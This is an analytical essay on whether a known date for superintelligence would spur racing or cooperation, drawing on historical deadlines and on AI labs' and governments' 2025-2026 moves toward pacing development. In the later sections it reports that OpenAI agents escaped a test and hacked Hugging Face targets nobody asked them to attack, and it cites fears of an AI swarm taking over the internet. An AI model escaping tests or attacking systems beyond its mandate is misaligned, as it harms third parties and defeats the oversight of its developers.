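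Even here, the deadline didn't stop some parties from keeping secrets. Many private organisations wouldn't share their test results, for fear of lawsuits or of helping competitors. The United States and Russia worried that a computer fault might look like a nuclear attack, so their officers spent the date change side by side in a monitoring centre in Colorado. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that Russia would not contribute its electronic early-warning data and offered only to pass on information by telephone. Some analysts suspected that Russia was hiding how far its warning system had decayed. Talks on what to share had broken down the previous spring, when NATO was bombing Serbia.

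### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

On 31 March 1958, just after its largest series of nuclear tests up to then, the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing and asked others to do the same. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. That summer, experts from both sides agreed in Geneva that a system to detect tests was feasible. On 22 August, President Eisenhower said the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a ban began, and proposed that they begin on 31 October, which gave both sides about ten weeks' notice.

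They used the time before the date to test nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had not tested since March. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) lists 19 Soviet tests on those Arctic islands between 30 September and 25 October, including two that failed. Their combined yield was about 12.8 megatons, roughly four fifths of the site's total for the year.

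The American rush was much smaller in yield. It was a series of 37 tests in Nevada, which began on 12 September and quickened towards the end. The appendix to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War* lists 17 of them from 22 to 30 October, including four on the last day. Together they released only about 37 kilotons. Seven were safety experiments, which checked that a weapon wouldn't go off by accident. The Americans had already tested in the Pacific from April to August. They carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the increase partly to the expected halt, which led the laboratories to rush as many types of device to the range as they could, and partly to an arms race that was speeding up anyway.

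Rivals hurried to test before a ban because they would keep what they learned from each test, even though no single test would have won the arms race.

The moratorium nevertheless held for nearly three years. The Soviet Union carried out two small tests on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened, but Eisenhower kept to the suspension, and neither country tested again until September 1961. According to the Nevada National Security Site, the United States had originally meant to stop for only one year, so the moratorium also had a known end date, but it continued past it. Backward induction no longer gives rivals a reason to defect early if they can add another round, and the two countries were still negotiating.

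The pause ended without warning on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. According to Khalturin and colleagues, it had used the pause to prepare an area on Novaya Zemlya for explosions of around 100 megatons. Between 10 September and 4 November it set off 24 atmospheric tests on the islands, with a total yield of 86 megatons. One of them, at about 58 megatons, is still the largest man-made explosion. According to the Nevada National Security Site's *NTS 50th Anniversary Newsletter*, the United States resumed on 15 September, but began with low-yield underground experiments. In 1962 it carried out 96 tests, more than in any other year.

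Building the test area did not violate the moratorium, which covered only explosions. A pause in AI training that let developers keep buying chips would have the same weakness, and the side that planned to leave first would benefit most.

The negotiators could not agree on inspections. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In August 1963 the two sides signed a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, oceans and space but allowed them underground. The two busiest years of American testing, 1958 and 1962, each came just before an agreement to restrict it.

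### The naval treaties that expired in 1936

In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to stop building battleships, with a few exceptions, and to hold the American, British and Japanese fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt. Both treaties were due to expire at the end of 1936, so each navy had more than six years to plan for the day it could build freely again.

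Britain planned for that day. It began work on a new class of battleship in 1933 and knew it would have to place orders in mid-1936 to lay the keels on 1 January 1937, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. The Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Building* (1936) reported that in July 1936 the minister in charge of the navy told the House of Commons that the keels would be laid at the earliest moment the treaty permitted. On New Year's Day shipyards laid two, for the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*. The Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937) added that at least two more would follow that year.

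Japan had been secretly planning since 1934 to build ships far larger than any treaty had allowed. It laid down the first, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. At about 64,000 tons, the ship was nearly twice the old limit of 35,000. President Roosevelt had persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States laid down its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937.

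Britain waited for the date, even though it had good reason to want its ships sooner. Backward induction might suggest starting a few months early, since the treaty was about to lapse and nobody could punish Britain for long. But a battleship took about four years to build and a keel on a slipway is hard to hide, so a few months' head start would have gained Britain little and given its rivals plenty of time to respond. A lead of a few months in AI could be worth far more, and is easier to conceal.

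Starting first also put Britain at a disadvantage. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty limiting battleships to 14-inch guns. According to the Navy General Board, it allowed 16-inch guns if any of the powers that had signed the 1922 treaty failed to ratify the new one by 1 April 1937. Japan did not ratify it, and the Americans gave the *North Carolina* 16-inch guns. By then Britain had been building its two ships around 14-inch guns for three months. Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard* (2019) notes that the British had started studying larger designs before anyone used the clause, but those were for later ships.

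The naval race that followed the expiry date grew out of an older quarrel. Many Japanese admirals had resented the 5:5:3 ratio from the start, and by 1935 their government was demanding parity. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference on 15 January 1936. According to the Naval Institute's history, the British and Americans were also confident of winning a race, and governments had come to see spending on warships as a way to revive their economies. An earlier deadline had a better result. The original halt in battleship building was due to end in 1931, and the 1930 conference extended it in time. The three powers also agreed there to meet again five years later. The approaching date brought them to negotiate both times, but they reached a deal only in 1930, when all three still wanted one.

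### Stockpiling before export controls

The fourth case is the US effort since 2019 to slow China's progress in chips and AI by restricting what companies can sell there. It involves no agreement between the rivals, though the United States has persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to add their own restrictions. Chinese buyers have often known roughly when a new rule would start, or at least suspected one was coming.

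In the clearest example, from 2023, Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September, after months of public discussion. China imported nearly $5 billion of such equipment in June and July, about 70% more than in the same months of 2022, according to Chinese customs data. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, had licences to keep shipping some of the newly restricted models until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third.

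Not all of that increase was stockpiling. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, for machines that make older kinds of chip, which it had previously been too busy to deliver. Sales to China also stayed high in early 2024, after the licences ended. The deadline probably explains part of the increase, but we can't tell how much from the sales figures.

Buyers of finished AI chips behaved similarly. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips because they feared new American controls. Only about $1 billion worth was due that year. In October the United States published new limits with about a month's notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied to its main AI chips immediately. The orders due in 2024 then couldn't be filled without a licence, so cutting the notice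 period limited what the companies gained by ordering early.

Chips that arrived before the deadline kept working after it, so buying early was worthwhile for these companies even if they weren't trying to beat anyone.

### What the cases have in common

| Date | Gain from acting before the date, or first after it | What the parties did | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers fail, 1 January 2000 | None from being first, and some saving from starting late | Repaired their systems and shared what they learned | Wide, but some parties kept secrets |
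| Test moratorium starts, 31 October 1958 | Test results that a ban couldn't take away | 37 American tests from 12 September and 19 Soviet ones from 30 September | Held for nearly three years |
| Naval limits end, 31 December 1936 | A slightly earlier start on ships that took years to build | Designed ships in advance and laid them down in 1937 | Collapsed before the date |
| Export controls start, 2023 | Chips and machines that kept working afterwards | Bought early | None on offer |

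The rush didn't prevent cooperation in any of the four cases. In 1958 there was both a rush to test and a moratorium on testing. The rush may even have made the moratorium easier to accept, since weapons laboratories that had just tested everything they had ready would lose less by stopping. This is a guess, and the rush may instead have made the moratorium harder to accept, because each side could see the other hurrying. The naval powers had already failed to agree before anyone started building the new ships, and the Chinese companies had no agreement for a rush to undermine.

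The parties seem to have hurried when they could get something valuable and keep it after the date. The year 2000 problem offered no such prize, and it produced by far the widest cooperation. Four cases are too few to prove the connection, and they differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the models of AI races, in which most of the harm comes from a prize that the winner can keep.

Three of the dates marked the start or end of a rule and the fourth marked a failure, but none marked the arrival of a technology that might settle the contest for good. The Soviet Union and the United States expected to remain rivals after October 1958, as the navies did after 1936, so each had to consider how its rivals would respond. A developer that expected superintelligence to protect it from retaliation would have less reason to consider this. These cases therefore can't rule out a commitment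 problem.

These cases are better evidence about a different date, the start of a pause in AI development. If developers had ten weeks' notice of a pause, they would probably try to finish their largest training runs first, as the weapons laboratories did with their tests. The superpowers survived that rush, although it spread fallout around the world, but the last AI training run before a pause might be the one that crosses the danger threshold. Governments could give very little notice, as the United States did with Nvidia's chips. They could also set the limit at the level of capability that developers had reached before the announcement, so that developers would gain nothing by finishing a more capable system before the pause began. Either would be harder for rival countries to arrange than for one government acting alone, because the countries would have to negotiate the pause first,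 and developers could learn from the negotiations that it was coming.

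## How have labs and governments acted as the expected date drew nearer?

Over 2025 and 2026, the dates that many people expected for superintelligence moved closer, although nobody agreed on one. This was a rough test of how a known date would affect AI developers and governments. Their behavior in those two years is weak evidence because so much else changed at the same time, but it is the only evidence that involves the actual rivals.

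Vice President JD Vance read "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project that put a date on superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look*. In the scenario, superintelligence leads either to human extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI strategy that treated unchallenged American dominance as a national security imperative. The scenario probably had little influence on the strategy, since the administration wanted to lead in AI anyway, and Vance may not have believed the date. Still, this is a case of a senior politician seeing a detailed forecast while his government chose to race.

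### Offers to stop if everyone else did

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) asked what exactly makes it difficult to coordinate a pause in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI is a huge and imminent risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If these four decided to pause, Grace thinks they could surely win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. The leader of China would also have to agree, but Grace suspects nobody has tried very hard to persuade him.

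By the end of June, Anthropic had said in writing that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic added that several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that somebody would have to decide what starts and ends a pause.

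This offer committed Anthropic to little, because nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. It has no value in a prisoner's dilemma, but it has some in a coordination game because it makes each developer a little more confident that another would join in.

### What employees and forecasters asked for

In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September 1,386 people had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask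 anyone to start pacing it.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That is a good reason in theory, because private fears alone may not stop a race. After July, a researcher at Google could see that OpenAI's chief scientist was worried, and could assume that people at OpenAI had seen the names from Google too. But their employers' plans did not become common knowledge, and few signatories can decide whether their company trains its next model.

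The AI Futures Project published a more ambitious proposal that summer, "AI 2040: Plan A". It calls for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments would choose the arrival date instead of trying to discover it, which is possible only because the date depends on how much effort goes into building superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time by forbidding runaway acceleration. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. AI would spread widely, so that no company or country had a monopoly. And progress would be reversible, in that data centres built after the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed. The last principle addresses the problem in Gan's model, where a growing stock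 of chips shortens the time a cheat needs to catch up.

The plan's supporters are optimistic about verification. They say about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. They are much less optimistic about politics, and give the plan or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would put the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

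Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. If he is right, the leader gives up less by slowing down alone than most race models imply.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

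Other AI executives publicly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman also promised to bring in evaluators with the same kind of access.

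The four people whom Grace had named in April agreed in public within nine hours. This supports Grace's view that agreement among a few leaders is easier than it looks. But they agreed only on a direction. Nobody had said how much to slow down, and a developer that meant to keep racing could have endorsed the essay too.

Amodei argues that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He hopes for "a year or two" of extra time, so even a perfect agreement among American companies would probably give him less than he wants unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. Export controls, which Amodei wants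 to keep, might make China fall further behind.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Nine days after the essay appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit against the four companies. The plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

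In June, Felstead had explained the legal risk of a joint pause. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

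The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the labs design it. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A formal pact is the riskiest design. A middle option is for each lab to hire the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses, but one lab's failed test would still hold back the others. Arguing that the pause is for safety might not protect the labs. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the purpose of antitrust law.

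Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more credible to rivals, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made a deal. In a coordination game, the labs might manage without a deal. Each could separately let evaluators in and publish their findings, and the others could decide whether to do the same. Amodei's first step works this way.

The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both regulation and exemptions were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

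Most antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted regulators to explain what they would allow. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of sharing research, but a joint pause is a harder case. Felstead notes that a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages even if they expected to win.

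Congress could remove this legal obstacle by requiring developers to stop at a given level of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thought this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The obstacle doesn't explain why the United States has no deal with China.

### Whom would a slowdown protect?

Some critics think the leading companies want to slow down out of self-interest. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls to slow down were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects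 to Amodei's proposal that the federal government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, comparing it to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs.

Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had already made the same accusation in 2025, when Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

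Economic theory gives the critics some support. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, firms that decide jointly stop earlier than firms that decide alone, because they consider the business they take from each other. Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements with that motive. A pause could therefore be both safer for the public and more profitable for the companies, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which the companies cared about more.

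The steps companies take alone are more informative. A company that delays its own model while its rivals carry on isn't directly protecting itself from competition. A rule that stops others from releasing models is more suspect, especially if only large companies can afford the tests it requires. But even a self-interested agreement might hold, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as the companies say, a profitable slowdown would still be better than a race. The critics' point matters most in designing the rules, which people outside the companies should write.

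### What the governments agreed to

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

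The accord is weak evidence of restraint because its terms were so undemanding. Even Nvidia signed it, though the company sells the chips that a slowdown would make less urgent. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had dissented from the calls for a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. The accord does extend outside evaluation beyond the companies that volunteered for it, which could matter later if rivals need to check on one another.

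The US government has intervened more forcefully at least once. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If so, the government can slow a frontier company when it wants to.

The United States and China have taken a smaller step. During a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The hotline can help keep one country from misreading an accident in the other, a danger neither wants, as American and Russian officers did by sitting side by side on the last night of 1999. It doesn't limit what either country builds, so it falls far short of the verified slowdown in Plan A, but officials who talk regularly about incidents may find it easier to discuss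 limits.

### Six weeks' delay, and two or three days

On 30 November, Amodei reported that Anthropic, acting on its own, had put its embedded evaluators to work and postponed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic had paused model launches and would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

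He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. On this estimate, each day gained requires two to three weeks without pretraining.

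The two assessments are hard to reconcile. If the delay sets Anthropic's progress back by only a few days, it can't be a large sacrifice in the race to superintelligence, and rivals have little reason to see it as proof of restraint. It might still be a large commercial sacrifice if customers get the next model six weeks late. The security work could also matter more than those few days, because a stolen model would let a rival skip many of the steps toward superintelligence.

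Waiting before using new models for research has more effect, because the delays add up from one model to the next. For a future law, Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated how much this would achieve. The first two columns of figures here are Lifland's medians and the last is theirs:

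| Wait before each new model is used for research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (60 in the last column) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait gains only about four months, while Amodei wants a year or two. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The estimates also assume that developers keep to the wait throughout, whereas Anthropic has promised 14 days as an experiment.

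Critics wanted a much greater slowdown than Amodei proposed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared him to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to continue as slowly as it could without losing.

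Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's offer in June to pause temporarily if others verifiably did. Anthropic has become more willing to slow down by itself as the expected date has come closer, but Amodei doesn't seem to have become more willing to pause.

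### Racing in the same months

The companies went on competing. On the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, it also announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman had put off selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", but the company can buy the same chips with money it raises privately.

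Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. In its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning proves little by itself, because lawyers put every conceivable risk into a prospectus, but Amodei says much the same elsewhere. Ignorance of the danger therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic is raising money to go faster.

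Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the same tension in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices, and he admits that this works best for the company in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore has to race to superintelligence to lead on safety, and that its rivals copy its racing as well as its safety practices.

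The American government was also inconsistent. On the morning of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of attitude in China.

### Was it the date?

Nobody can say how much of this behaviour the nearer date caused, because three things changed at almost the same time:

| 2026 | Published forecasts | Incidents and signs of faster progress | Response |
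|---|---|---|---|
| April | AI Futures Project moves its dates closer | | |
| July | | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform | Employees ask for tools to pace AI |
| August | AI Futures Project hardly changes its dates | | |
| September | | | Four lab heads support pacing; companies sign the accord |
| November | AI Futures Project moves its main forecast to 2027 | METR publishes its estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic announces its delay and 14-day wait |

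The largest change in the labs' public position came in September, soon after the best-known forecasters had said their dates were holding steady. This was two months before METR's report led many people to bring their forecasts forward, as Mowshowitz describes. So published forecasts probably didn't prompt the lab heads to change their position.

Amodei gives two other reasons in his September essay. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

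His first reason is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner. The people who run the labs see such evidence months before forecasters do, so the dates they privately expect may have moved over the summer. His second reason is about danger. Everyone in the industry could read about the same incident and knew that their rivals had read about it too, while nothing about the date was shared so widely. If the incident did more than the faster progress to bring the lab heads together, that would fit the laboratory experiments, where people cooperated much better when they knew the danger point and about equally well whether or not they knew the deadline.

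Another explanation is political. Amodei's essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, while some members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules, and Sacks wondered whether it was an election stunt. Anthropic announced its delay after the election, which makes a stunt less likely. But the company could still have been trying to avoid harsher rules, because calls for new restrictions were growing.

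Anthropic's delay in November is more likely to have been a response to a nearer date. It followed the new forecasts, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. But he doesn't mention forecasts as a reason either, and Anthropic presumably knew how much its AI was speeding up its own research before METR made this public.

Even an accurate forecast may not help people prepare. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in an essay that he and his colleagues had been confident AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but knowing this in advance hardly helped. They still had to study each system when it arrived, deal with risks they could not have foreseen, and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. Brundage has since disowned the essay, but Amodei takes a similar view of the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made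 little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

That is a fair point about alignment research, but less so about everything else a slowdown requires. Companies didn't need to see the models of 2026 to let evaluators into their offices, and governments could have told them years ago what antitrust law allows. If companies and governments had been sure in 2023 that superintelligence was five years away, they could have started on both then.
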